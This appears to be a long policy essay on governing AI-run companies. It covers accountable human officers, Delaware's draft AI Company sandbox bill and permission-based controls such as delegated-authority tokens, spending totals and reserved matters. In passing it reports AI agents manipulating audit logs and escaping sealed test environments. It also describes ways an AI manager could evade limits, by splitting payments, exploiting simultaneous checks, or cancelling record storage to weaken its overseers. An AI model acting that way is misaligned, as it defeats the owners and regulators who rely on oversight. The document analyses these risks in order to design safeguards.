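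The Buenos Aires researchers worry about a different effect. If the humans responsible for an automated company are too far removed from the consequences of its decisions, they may have an incentive to supervise it less, as iProfesional reports. This seems most likely where investors take the profits and a hired administrator takes the blame, because the investors decide how much to spend on monitoring and may prefer an administrator who signs quickly and asks for little. The researchers add that many copies of an AI system can run at once. One person could therefore answer for the same system in 200 companies, and a single fault could ruin all of them at the same time.

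Supporters of the accountable person can reasonably reply that senior people have always answered for work they could not follow in detail. The head of a bank, for example, cannot reconstruct every trade. British regulation already applies this idea to banks, which since 2016 have had to name a senior manager for each main area of their business. Regulators can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. On this model, the accountable person would answer for choosing the system, setting its limits, watching its results and acting on warnings, but would not have to explain every step of a valuation.

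The reply works only if the accountable person has powers over the AI system like those a bank manager has over a trader. A manager who distrusts a trader can demand an explanation, cut the trader's limits and send the trader home the same day. An administrator whom investors hired only to sign documents may be unable to do any of this to the company's AI system, in which case Elish's description would fit them.

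### Powers an accountable person would need

An accountable person would first need to know what the system is doing. They would need its records, the material it worked from, and notice of every change to its model or instructions, because someone who learns of a change only after a bad decision is too late to prevent that decision. For SKAI, they would need to know who uploads the board papers and who can alter its configuration.

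The named human would also need to be able to refuse consent to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the sale of a factory. Argentina's draft reserves sales of all or a substantial part of a company's assets for the shareholders, and lets a company's articles require their consent for other decisions. Consent matters more because article 93 binds a company to almost anything its legal representative signs, even if the representative exceeded their powers. However, a person asked to approve hundreds of decisions might not have time to judge them.

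For everything else, the accountable person should be able to narrow the system's powers or suspend it at once, without waiting for a board meeting or the vendor. Somebody then has to run the business. The Argentine draft requires a company with only one administrator and no supervisory body to name a human substitute in case the administrator is absent. A company with no employees would need a similar plan for the absence of its AI system.

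The freedom to use their other powers is the hardest power to secure for administrators. If shareholders can remove an administrator at any time without giving a reason, one who suspends a profitable system may be dismissed within days. But easy removal also makes the administrator answerable to the owners. Article 108 of the draft protects administrators from liability for a harmful decision if they formally record an objection, notify the supervisory body if there is one, and take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but it does not protect them from dismissal. A law could go further and require shareholders to give a regulator their reasons for dismissing an administrator who had recently suspended the system.

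Compensation is better handled separately, because few individuals could pay for the failure of a large company. Aralova proposes that the company should compensate outsiders for harm done by an AI director and that compulsory insurance should cover the company's own losses, after an independent body has investigated. Aralova intends this model to work without anyone watching the system's internal operations. It would work just as well alongside an accountable person, who could face penalties for their own neglect while the insurer paid the rest.

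The accountable person would be expensive, because someone who can interpret the system's records, and whom the owners trust to halt the business, is a senior employee with a salary to match. For a small automated company, that salary could use up much of what it saved by having no staff. Delaware's draft avoids that cost by placing the fiduciary duties on the company's owner.

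## The view that an AI system may run a company under state supervision

Some people would let an AI system run a company without a human manager. They rely for safety on an owner with money at stake and on state officials, who decide which of these companies may start and can shut them down. Delaware's draft bill of 2 June 2026 is the most detailed plan of this kind. The argument for it starts from the possibility that software can already control an ordinary company without state supervision.

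### Software in control of an ordinary company

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, explained how a program could run a company in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). LLC statutes let owners write almost any rules into the operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, so the agreement can require the company to follow a particular program's outputs. In Bayern's scheme, a person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts such an agreement and then withdraws. The LLC is still a legal person, and the agreement makes the program's outputs the company's decisions. The program is not a legal person, but it can buy, sell and sign contracts through a company that has no human members.

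The scheme may fail when the human owner withdraws, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that goes a few months without a member. It therefore needs a state that lets the operating agreement override that rule. A less ambitious version avoids the problem by keeping a human owner who takes no part in the business.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's summary, the essay found that the laws of several states do not clearly bar an AI agent from running a company without any human in charge. In Delaware, this could be true only of LLCs and similar forms, because a corporation's directors there must be human.

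Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, whose department registers companies, had earlier sounded more doubtful. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. Both statements may be right, because a human can file the papers once and then leave software to run the company.

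### The case for a new legal form

Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution in July 2025 to develop an AI sandbox programme (Delaware News, 2025). A subcommittee of the AI Commission then worked on the bill, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer, was the principal drafter. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argued for the bill publicly in July 2026. Nay runs Norm Ai, a firm that sells compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework for AICs.

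Supporters of this view argue that a ban would fail, because people would run such companies anyway, offshore or on anonymous networks that no court can reach. They would rather give the AI system a legal form that makes it visible and gives injured people someone to sue.

Suppose an AI agent orders $80,000 of machine parts and never pays. If the supplier cannot find out who runs the agent, it has nobody to sue. An AIC would need a name that identifies it as one and a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, where the supplier could deliver a lawsuit. The AIC would also have capital to pay from and a signed record of the order. Before doing business with the supplier, it would have had to disclose its owner's name and contact details, the date its test ends and where to complain. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* supports part of this reasoning, arguing that existing tort, contract and agency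 law cannot close the accountability gap alone because the law also needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace causes and establish who had authority.

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is a problem when software manages the defendant. The Delaware General Assembly draft would therefore presume that an AI agent and its company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. The presumption about knowledge is very broad, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive a great deal. An AIC would struggle, for example, to plead ignorance of a published safety warning about the parts it resold.

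However, the supplier could also sue an ordinary LLC. The AIC adds the required capital, the record, the disclosures and the presumptions, but these help only people who deal with companies that have chosen to become AICs. An owner who disliked supervision could stay with an ordinary LLC, because the draft does not change the LLC statute. The draft rules out Bayern's scheme only for AICs, which must have exactly one member and dissolve if they lose it.

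### One approval, at the start

The draft would set up a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test something new for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. A Sandbox Committee would decide who can join. Its ten voting members would be the Secretary of State, as chair; the Attorney General; the Chief Justice; the chair of the AI Commission; two lawyers and two AI specialists chosen by the governor; and two people chosen by the Secretary of State. The committee would need six votes to act. Delaware's governor also appoints the Secretary of State, so the governor would directly or indirectly choose seven of the ten members.

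The Secretary of State, acting as Sandbox Administrator, would have ten business days to check an application, consult any agency whose rules it affects and make a recommendation. The committee would have to decide within 30 days of the filing. It could extend this deadline once by up to 30 days, or agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60 days. Nobody could appeal against the decision.

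In that time the committee has to judge whether the applicant understands its own system and can "test, monitor, assess, and terminate" it while protecting the firms it deals with. The applicant must describe the risks to outsiders and list the state rules from which it wants an exemption. An agency can veto any exemption from the rules it administers. The applicant must also submit a plan for winding down the test, whether the test runs its full term, the owner ends it early or the state stops it. In the last case, the plan must include emergency measures for promptly ending any unauthorised activity by the AI agent.

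The applicant must also swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent, at the end of the test or sooner. The draft does not require a demonstration, which would be stronger evidence than an oath. However, the committee may ask for any further information, so it could make applicants shut an agent down in front of an inspector.

Once the committee has admitted a company, no human has to approve anything in its ordinary business except starting a lawsuit. The AI manager could immediately sell a factory if the sale fell within the company's stated purpose, or decide to pay money out to the owner as long as enough capital remained. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AI agent could file and defend lawsuits, but under section 81-702 only the member may start one in the AIC's name.

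An owner who wanted more control might try to create reserved matters, for example by writing into the operating agreement that the manager may not sell property without the owner's consent. It is unclear how far this could go, because the manager must comply with the operating agreement, but the agreement cannot change the section that puts the manager in charge. A court would have to decide how many consents an owner could demand before the owner, and not the AI agent, was in effect the manager.

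### Records that nobody has to read

The draft provides more material for review. Besides the signed record of the manager's actions, the sandbox rules cover all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The owner must keep all test records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. The owner can read any of the company's records, and the Administrator can inspect them on request. The owner must also tell the Administrator about adverse events, security breaches and failed tests.

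In Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, cited an attorney's review of the logs as a further protection. The June draft does not require an attorney or anyone else to read the logs, so an owner could run an AIC for two years without opening them, unless the committee's own rules required more.

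A reader would also need a reason to trust the log, because the manager writes it. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. The owner could capture the agent's inputs and outputs on a separate system and compare them with the log. The draft requires the owner to keep this data, but does not require the owner to prevent the agent from accessing it.

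Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that many of the records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Committee members would have to keep the records confidential, although officials could share them with other agencies. The committee must publish a final report, but could do so as late as six months after the last test ends. If the supervisors missed a problem, journalists and academics would therefore have little chance of noticing it while the company was still running.

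### Stopping the company and replacing its manager

The Administrator's emergency power is the strongest control in the draft. The Administrator may suspend an owner's participation immediately, without going to court, on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has broken the law, is breaking it or is about to. The Administrator may also do this if the company strays outside its stated purpose or harms the interests of Delaware's residents. An AI manager would get neither the weeks of notice nor the hearing that a British director gets when shareholders want to remove them. The owner can appeal to the Sandbox Committee, but no further. The Secretary of State would chair that committee, which hears appeals against the Secretary's own decisions.

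The Administrator can also end the test and order the company dissolved, although the company's contracts may remain in force afterwards. The draft calls ending a test "revocation", which in effect removes the AI manager. The Administrator has no express power to remove only part of the manager's authority, for example by barring property sales while letting the company continue to pay its suppliers.

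The owner can do this by amending the operating agreement, reducing the agent's abilities or narrowing the company's statement of purpose, which is on file with the state. Narrowing the statement is particularly useful because the draft treats outsiders as knowing whatever a public filing contains. A buyer who signed a deal outside the new purpose could not easily claim to have relied on the old one.

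The owner's power to dismiss the manager is implied rather than express. The draft defines the manager as the AI agent that "the member has designated", and a member who can designate one agent can presumably designate another. The owner may also change the agent's structure, abilities and training, and needs to amend the operating agreement only if the change would make the agreement's summary of them incorrect. An owner could therefore replace nearly everything about a manager without formally removing it. The owner can also dissolve the company at any time.

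The detailed rules that govern votes on human directors are less necessary when a company has a single owner and its manager has no rights. An express clause would still help if the software's vendor disputed the dismissal or if a bank wanted proof of who now controlled the company's account.

After a dismissal, the owner must run the business itself until it designates a new agent. An owner that treated its AIC as a passive investment would therefore need somebody who could take over a company with no staff, perhaps during a crisis. Even if the owner is running the company, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General may ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it once it has gone 30 days without an AI agent.

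### A duty that only the owner can enforce

Section 81-405 places fiduciary duties on the member and none on the AI manager. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which directors and officers owe these duties and a shareholder who merely holds shares does not. The reversal is sensible in one respect, because the owner, unlike the software, has assets to lose.

Enforcing the duty would be difficult, however. The member owes it to the AIC, and only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so a member that neglected to supervise the manager would have to sue itself. A court-appointed receiver winding up the company could perhaps bring the claim instead. A member in breach would also lose its right to have the AIC cover its legal costs. But the draft gives creditors no express right to sue for a breach, so their protection depends mainly on the rules about capital and liability.

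### The missing limits on the agent

Fasken describes two safeguards that would make the proposal considerably stricter. Each AIC's AI system would need to have limits on the company's authorised activities encoded in it before deployment, and it would have to check every proposed activity against those limits before going ahead. The June draft includes neither rule. It sets limits in legal documents, the statement of purpose and the operating agreement, but does not require anyone to build them into the software.

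The most likely source is Norm Ai's product. In *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, The Innovation Attorney describes the firm's three-part compliance model. Norm Ai's staff encode a company's limits of authority into the agent before deployment, a supervisory AI system checks each action against them in real time, and attorneys review material transactions. The first two parts match Fasken's account, and the third resembles the attorney review that Griffith mentioned. In a background paper for the proposal, which WHYY obtained (*‘Not putting brakes on’*), Norm Ai's executives write that an agent's design, objectives, tools, data and AI supervisors can all restrain it, but concede that its behaviour "may not be fully predictable".

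Unless a later version of the bill has added these safeguards, descriptions of the proposal have probably confused the bill's requirements with the features of one vendor's system. The committee may attach conditions to any approval, so it could require encoded limits for admission. Without that requirement, an owner could comply with the draft while using a cheaper agent that has no supervisory layer.

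### The liability shield

Like the owners of an ordinary LLC, the owner of an AIC is not automatically liable for the company's debts. Section 81-303 adds that, if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, an injured person cannot reach the owner's money just by arguing either that the company was only the owner's instrument or that the AI manager acted as the owner's agent.

To count as adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State to set. It must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it.

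Limited liability can leave customers with fewer people to sue when software runs the company. If a human manager of an LLC defrauds a customer, the customer can usually sue the manager personally as well as the company. An AIC has no human manager, so if it runs out of money, the customer needs a claim against the owner or perhaps the software's developer.

This affects an owner's decision to pay for oversight, as an invented example shows. An owner puts $250,000 into an AIC and can lose no more than that. Each year, the AI manager has a 3 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm to other businesses. If the owner hires someone to read the logs and halt suspicious transactions, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

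The benefit to society is the two-point reduction multiplied by the harm, or 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000 a year. The owner's benefit is the same reduction multiplied by what the owner could lose, or at most 0.02 × $250,000 = $5,000 a year. If the reviewer costs $60,000 a year, hiring one leaves society $140,000 better off but the owner at least $55,000 worse off, so an owner who thinks only about money will not do it.

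A higher capital requirement would narrow the gap. With $3 million at stake, the owner's benefit would reach $60,000, just enough to cover the reviewer's salary. But a requirement that high would keep out most small companies, including harmless ones. An owner with a valuable reputation, or a profitable AIC it wanted to keep, would have more to lose than its capital and might hire the reviewer anyway.

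Two sections of the draft might remove the $250,000 limit. Section 81-402 requires the member to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. A company that owes $10 million and has $250,000 is not adequately capitalised. Read literally, the two sections would make the member pay the difference, which would leave little of the member's limited liability. A court might well reject that reading, because section 81-303 protects the member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The legislature ought to settle the point before anyone forms an AIC, because the member's incentive to supervise depends heavily on it.

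Even the literal reading would not help much if the owner were a company with no assets. The sandbox admits only Delaware entities, so an individual would have to form a company to own the AIC, and that company would normally have limited liability too. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to remain adequately capitalised.

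### What an owner should have known

The liability shield has exceptions, even when the AIC is adequately capitalised. The member is liable if it caused or allowed the company to do business that it knew or "should have known" was outside the statement of purpose. It is also liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines such a violation to include conduct that the violator "should have known" the law prohibits, a standard closer to carelessness than to the ordinary meaning of "willful".

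The phrase "should have known" means that an owner gains no protection by leaving the logs unread, because a court can ask what a reasonable owner would have found in them. If only actual knowledge counted, an owner would be safest not reading them.

In the example, suppose a court would hold an owner without a reviewer liable for the full $10 million in 30 per cent of cases, and would never hold an owner with a reviewer liable for more than the company's $250,000 capital. Without a reviewer, the owner's expected loss when harm occurs is 0.3 × $10 million plus 0.7 × $250,000, or $3.175 million. At a 3 per cent chance of harm, that is about $95,000 a year. With a reviewer, the chance of harm is 1 per cent and the expected loss is $2,500 a year. The reviewer now saves the owner about $93,000 and costs $60,000, so a selfish owner would hire one. If courts held careless owners liable in only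 10 per cent of cases, the saving would fall to about $34,000 and the owner would not hire a reviewer. The owner would break even at a liability rate of roughly 19 per cent.

Nobody knows what the real percentage would be. The exceptions do not cover an AI manager that stays within its purpose and makes a disastrous mistake without breaking the law. If the agent breaks the law on its own initiative, the owner can deny having "used" the company to do so. It is also hard to say what an owner should have learned from a log with thousands of entries a day, and the draft sets no standard for how often the owner should check it.

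The committee could strengthen the incentive by insisting on narrow statements of purpose. An owner whose company may only "resell industrial bearings to manufacturers" should notice when it starts trading cryptocurrency, but a company with a purpose as broad as "online commerce" would seldom act outside it. Section 81-302 also preserves liability under other law for the member's own conduct. An injured business might therefore sue the owner for negligently deploying an agent with known faults, although it would have to persuade a court that this was the owner's own wrong and not merely the AIC's.

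### Objections and replies

Critics object most to the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that the most likely result is "an overly generous liability shield" that nobody has properly justified, according to TechRadar. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea a "solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's House, expects the shield to encourage owners to use riskier models, which is what one would expect from the reviewer example.

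Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the state is not trying to shield anyone and wants to define who is liable when something goes wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that the shield exists only inside the sandbox, for owners who follow the rules. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the shield would be a company's incentive to join. Both accounts can be true, since a rule that places liability on the AIC also removes it from the owner. The sponsors have yet to show that the owner would keep enough liability to have a reason to supervise properly.

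Hoffman's remark about a missing problem is harder to assess. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, pointed out in June that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its trading platforms and said that nobody was clearly accountable when such agents caused harm. This shows that businesses want to use AI agents, but not that they want companies without human managers. Morgan Stanley can also already be sued. The warning that AI-run businesses will otherwise move offshore fits poorly with Nay's earlier argument, because an owner who can already put software in charge of an American LLC has little reason to leave.

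Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the damage AI-run companies could do, and that the proposal gives little idea of which companies the gatekeepers would admit. Banking is the only business the draft excludes. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz, the drafter, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could, but doubted that any company would try.

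Griffith answers that the subcommittee spent a lot of time on protecting Delawareans, and that an AIC in the sandbox could not, for example, deal with the general public. The draft supports this, since it allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity and not an individual. That rule would keep an AI-run shop from serving consumers, but it would not protect a bystander whose data the company leaked or whose river it polluted.

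Burns also noted that the subcommittee did much of its drafting before the public learned of recent security breaches involving AI agents, some of which had escaped from the sealed computing environments where developers were testing them. Callahan replied that Delaware's sandbox is a legal framework, not a sealed environment, and likened it to a fire code rather than a firewall: "When a fire gets through a wall, nobody suggests scrapping the fire code." The distinction is correct, but the breaches still raise a problem for the draft's emergency power. An order to suspend a company works only if the owner can stop the agent, and the main assurance of that is the applicant's oath.

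In a letter to Governor Meyer on 26 October, James Comer objected to both the shield and how Delaware had made the policy. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he warned of "regulatory capture", in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November. Meyer dismissed the timing as political, five days before an election, and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

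The concern about capture has some basis. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the proposal's two public advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder of a firm that helped design it. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September, much less than the firm might earn if the committee required every AIC to use a system like its own. Griffith says that the subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State and was not looking for vendors.

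Delaware also has a financial interest. Fees and taxes on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit" to the state. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so a handful of test companies would bring in almost nothing. Delaware would earn much more only if it made the form permanent and thousands of owners adopted it. The officials who judge the trial would so have a reason to call it a success, and the confidentiality rules would make their judgement hard to check.

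### The bill before the January 2027 session

The proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Griffith said in late October that the full AI Commission had questions about it and had not yet sent it to the governor or the legislature. Legislators return in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs votes from three-fifths of all members of each house, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

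If the bill passes, the programme would have to start within six months of enactment and would run for 30 months. A single test may last up to 24 months, so only companies that enter in the programme's first six months could use all 24. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Congress could intervene before then. Burns thinks a federal takeover of corporate law is "the thing that could kill" Delaware's business of registering companies, which gives the state a reason to answer Comer's questions before it admits the first AIC.

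## The view that control belongs in the system's permissions

An AI system can sell a company's factory if it can use the company's electronic signature and bank account, whether or not it has the title of managing director. Some engineers and lawyers therefore want to build oversight into the system's permissions, meaning the accounts, signatures and data it can use. Delaware's draft sets an AI manager's limits in legal documents, which a court can enforce only after the manager has exceeded them. A bank's payment system can enforce a spending limit beforehand by rejecting any payment above it.

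Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this approach with road safety. Training an AI system to behave well resembles driver training, while the technical systems around it resemble traffic lights and roundabouts. A roundabout slows careless drivers as well as careful ones. In their example of a company run by AI agents, human managers can intervene in the agents' work, at least one human is accountable for each agent, and the company can easily reverse some decisions, such as changes to pay.

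Titles still have some effect, because a supplier may reasonably assume that a system called "managing director" can sign contracts. The company therefore needs to give outsiders a way to check the system's authority before they sign.

### Identity and delegated authority

An outsider first needs to know who is behind the system. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to a particular AI agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, as long as a court, for example, can obtain it. The link should identify a single running copy of the system, because two copies of the same model may work for different companies. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a more ambitious design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It includes a registry that ties every AI system to at least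 one legal person, so that banks and other businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered systems.

The next step is to delegate authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital token, a signed file that an agent presents when it asks a bank or another service to act. The token identifies the agent and the person delegating authority to it, lists what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date or an address where the service can check whether the person has withdrawn that authority. An AI managing director's token might let it buy steel from three named suppliers until 31 March, and each supplier could read those limits before accepting an order.

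An agent's authority can change during a deal, so checking it once at the start is not enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent with authority to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, its owner realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent has checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before the agent commits the company would prevent this.

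AI agents can also create other agents to help them. In Blycha and colleagues' design, an agent can pass on only the authority it already has, so a purchasing agent that is not allowed to sell property cannot create an agent that is.

### Limits, approvals and records

The simplest way to limit an agent's spending is to tell it the budget, which often works. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested sixteen models as shoppers and found they almost never bought an item priced 20 per cent above the user's stated limit. But models differ greatly when somebody tries to cheat them. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tests with dishonest charges or similar traps, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. South and colleagues therefore want the payment service to enforce the limit, so it holds even if someone deceives the agent.

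Some actions should wait for human approval. Under Blycha and colleagues' design, software outside the agent compares each proposed action with rules that a responsible person wrote in advance. The software allows the action, denies it, forwards it to another system that has the necessary information, or sends it to a human. The agent cannot suppress or bypass the request to the human.

The approval also has to apply to one exact transaction. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper by executives of the identity firm ChainIT, proposes computing a digital fingerprint from details such as the payee, account and amount. If a finance director approves $150,000 for a steel supplier and the agent then changes the account number, the fingerprint changes too and the payment fails.

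Finally, the company needs records that the AI system cannot edit. A separate computer can store each request, the rule that applied, the outcome and the name of any approver, and give the system permission to add entries but not to change or delete them.

South and colleagues suggest that a manager write the rules by describing the limits in ordinary language, having a language model translate them into precise terms, and checking the result. The check matters because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts.

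### An AI managing director with 200 staff

A manufacturer of commercial ovens with 200 staff and $40 million in annual sales might make an AI system its managing director, under a board with a human chair and a human finance director. The board would sort the system's decisions by size and by how easily the firm could undo them. Human consent does not make an action easier to undo, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so the board would have to look at the action itself.

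It also needs a practical definition of "reversible". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action by reversibility and consequence, and classes moving funds as irreversible. If the oven-maker did the same, two people would have to approve every $400 invoice. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how well someone can recover from them, and uses reversibility alongside severity rather than in place of it.

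The board follows that advice. It counts a decision as reversible if the firm could put everyone affected back where they were within 30 days, for less than $20,000. A mistaken payment of $400 meets this test even if the money can't be recovered, because the firm can absorb the loss. A dismissal fails it because the employee may have lost their home or moved away by then. A decision is large if it commits more than $20,000 or affects most of the firm's customers or staff.

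| Decision | Large? | Reversible? | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a $6,000 invoice from a regular supplier | No | Yes | Review within a week |
| Swap two employees' shifts | No | Yes | Review within a week |
| Order $150,000 of steel, with 30 days to cancel for a $7,500 fee | Yes | Yes | One approval |
| Raise all prices by 3 per cent | Yes | Yes | One approval |
| Dismiss an employee | No | No | Two approvals and a seven-day wait |
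| Sign a five-year warehouse lease | Yes | No | Two approvals and a seven-day wait |
| Sell the factory | Yes | No | Two approvals, a seven-day wait and the shareholders' consent |

The table saves a lot of human time. If the managing director makes 600 decisions a week, of which 12 are large but reversible and three are irreversible, the two human approvers give 12 + (3 × 2) = 18 approvals between them. If they had to approve all 600, they would probably suffer from what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", granting permission without a proper review.

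Requiring two approvals is an old practice. Blycha and colleagues cite the ancient Chinese state of Qin, where a commander who wanted to mobilise fifty or more armoured troops had to match one half of a bronze tally with the ruler's half. The rule made an exception for emergencies signalled by beacon fire. At the oven-maker, the second approver should not depend on the first for their job, or the second approval will add little.

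The waiting period gives the approvers time to change their minds. It also gives other people time to object, including the employee the firm plans to dismiss. But if the firm's ovens start catching fire, waiting seven days to recall them could get someone killed. The board could let the AI managing director stop sales at once, since that can be reversed, and let either human approver waive the wait for a recall. The system should not be able to declare an emergency itself, because it could then skip the waiting period at any time.

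### Running totals

A limit on single payments is easy to get round, even by accident. The oven-maker's managing director could make 30 payments of $19,000 in one day, $570,000 in all, and none of them would need approval. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases are each within the first limit but total $270, so software that checks only individual purchases would miss the breach.

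The board therefore requires approval for any payment that would take the managing director's unapproved spending above $100,000 in a day, $1 million in a month, or $50,000 a month with any one supplier. The supplier limit would catch a $150,000 order that the system had split into ten orders of $15,000. The totals should cover the previous 24 hours or 30 days rather than the calendar day or month. Otherwise the system could spend $100,000 just before midnight and another $100,000 just after.

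Blackburn and colleagues describe another problem, caused by simultaneous requests. Say the managing director has spent $90,000 of its daily $100,000 limit, and two requests for $8,000 arrive together. If the software checks both against the same balance, it will approve both, because each alone would bring the total to only $98,000, and spending will reach $106,000. The remedy is to set money aside for the first request before checking the second. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by AI agents, counts money set aside this way towards daily, weekly and monthly totals.

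Agents that the managing director creates must share its totals. Otherwise, ten agents with daily limits of $50,000 each could together spend $500,000 a day, even though each would have less authority than the managing director.

Totals matter for decisions other than spending, too. If the board lets the system raise the price of a single oven by up to 5 per cent a week, the system could raise it by 63 per cent in ten weeks. One dismissal a week would remove a quarter of the staff in 50 weeks. Two people would have approved each dismissal, but perhaps neither would have agreed to cut the workforce by a quarter.

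### Matters the system may never decide

Some decisions would let the AI managing director escape its other limits. The system may make proposals about them, but the board has to treat them as reserved matters and decide them itself:

- Its own powers, including its spending limits, its access to accounts and the table of approvals.
- Its version, including the underlying model, its instructions and any update. A new version may behave differently with the same permissions, and the board's earlier tests may no longer be a good guide to it.
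- Its overseers, including the appointment, pay and dismissal of the accountable person, the approvers and the auditors.
- Its records, including what the firm stores, for how long and who can read it.
- Its removal, including the choice of a successor.

The board also has to block indirect routes to the same results. An AI managing director with ordinary control over budgets could cancel the contract with the firm that stores its records, or give the finance director so much other work that they had no time to read requests. Neither action would cost much, so a spending limit would not prevent them. The rules need to name the suppliers and employees that oversight depends on.

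Reducing an agent's powers is less dangerous than expanding them. Blycha and colleagues would let a second AI system learn from the responsible person's past decisions and then tighten the agent's limits or require further approvals. Loosening anything would require a formal amendment by humans. Blycha and colleagues would also restrict how the second system tightens limits, since an agent that suddenly stopped paying a supplier could put the company in breach of contract.

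### Harmful uses of permitted acts

A system can do harm through actions that its permissions allow. Blycha and colleagues discuss an AI agent that makes an online business profitable by misleading customers about prices. The agent could do this while keeping each transaction below a set value and dealing only with approved customers. Similarly, the oven-maker's managing director could email restaurants a false warning that prices will double on Monday. It needs permission to email customers, and no payment limit would stop it from sending that email.

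The shopping tests show a milder version of this problem. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, models with permissive instructions were about as likely to buy at 90 per cent of the budget as at 12 per cent. A $20,000 limit may therefore prevent a $25,000 purchase but give the system no reason to look for a cheaper one. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine.

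More rules can close some of these gaps. Repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of the 141 scams the benchmark recorded, and ordinary software can catch both by comparing each bill with past receipts and the seller's price list. The benchmark paper also recommends that owners base a model's spending authority on its measured performance. But people have to think of a rule before it can help, and there is no complete list of the ways to mislead a customer.

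Loose goals are harder still to encode. South and colleagues distinguish permission to use a resource, such as a folder or database, from permission to perform a task. Software can easily enforce a rule about a folder because the rule identifies the folder exactly. An instruction to "act in the company's interest" is harder to enforce because competent directors could disagree about what it requires. If sales fall, for example, the oven-maker might cut research to protect its cash or borrow to protect its future. Blycha and colleagues plan an algorithm for fiduciary duty but leave its specification to a later paper.

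In the meantime, Blycha and colleagues would have another AI system judge each proposed action against a standard in ordinary language, such as "do not mislead customers", and refer doubtful cases to a human. How much this adds to the fixed rules depends on whether the two safeguards fail independently. If each misses one harmful email in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when the failures are independent, but one in ten gets through when both miss the same emails. Blycha and colleagues therefore suggest using different models for the agent and for the software that learns to supervise it.

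Permissions also do little to limit the influence of advice. VITAL, the algorithm at Deep Knowledge Ventures, could block the firm's investments without access to a bank account.

The approach also assumes that a system cannot obtain access that nobody gave it. If an agent can break into a payment system, a limit inside that system may not stop it. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards.

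### Law-following AI

One response to harmful but permitted acts is to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should be loyal to the person or company it works for, but only within the law. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its employer whenever it expects to get away with it. A law-following AI managing director would refuse to send the false price warning if doing so were illegal, even if its permissions allowed the email and the chair had ordered it.

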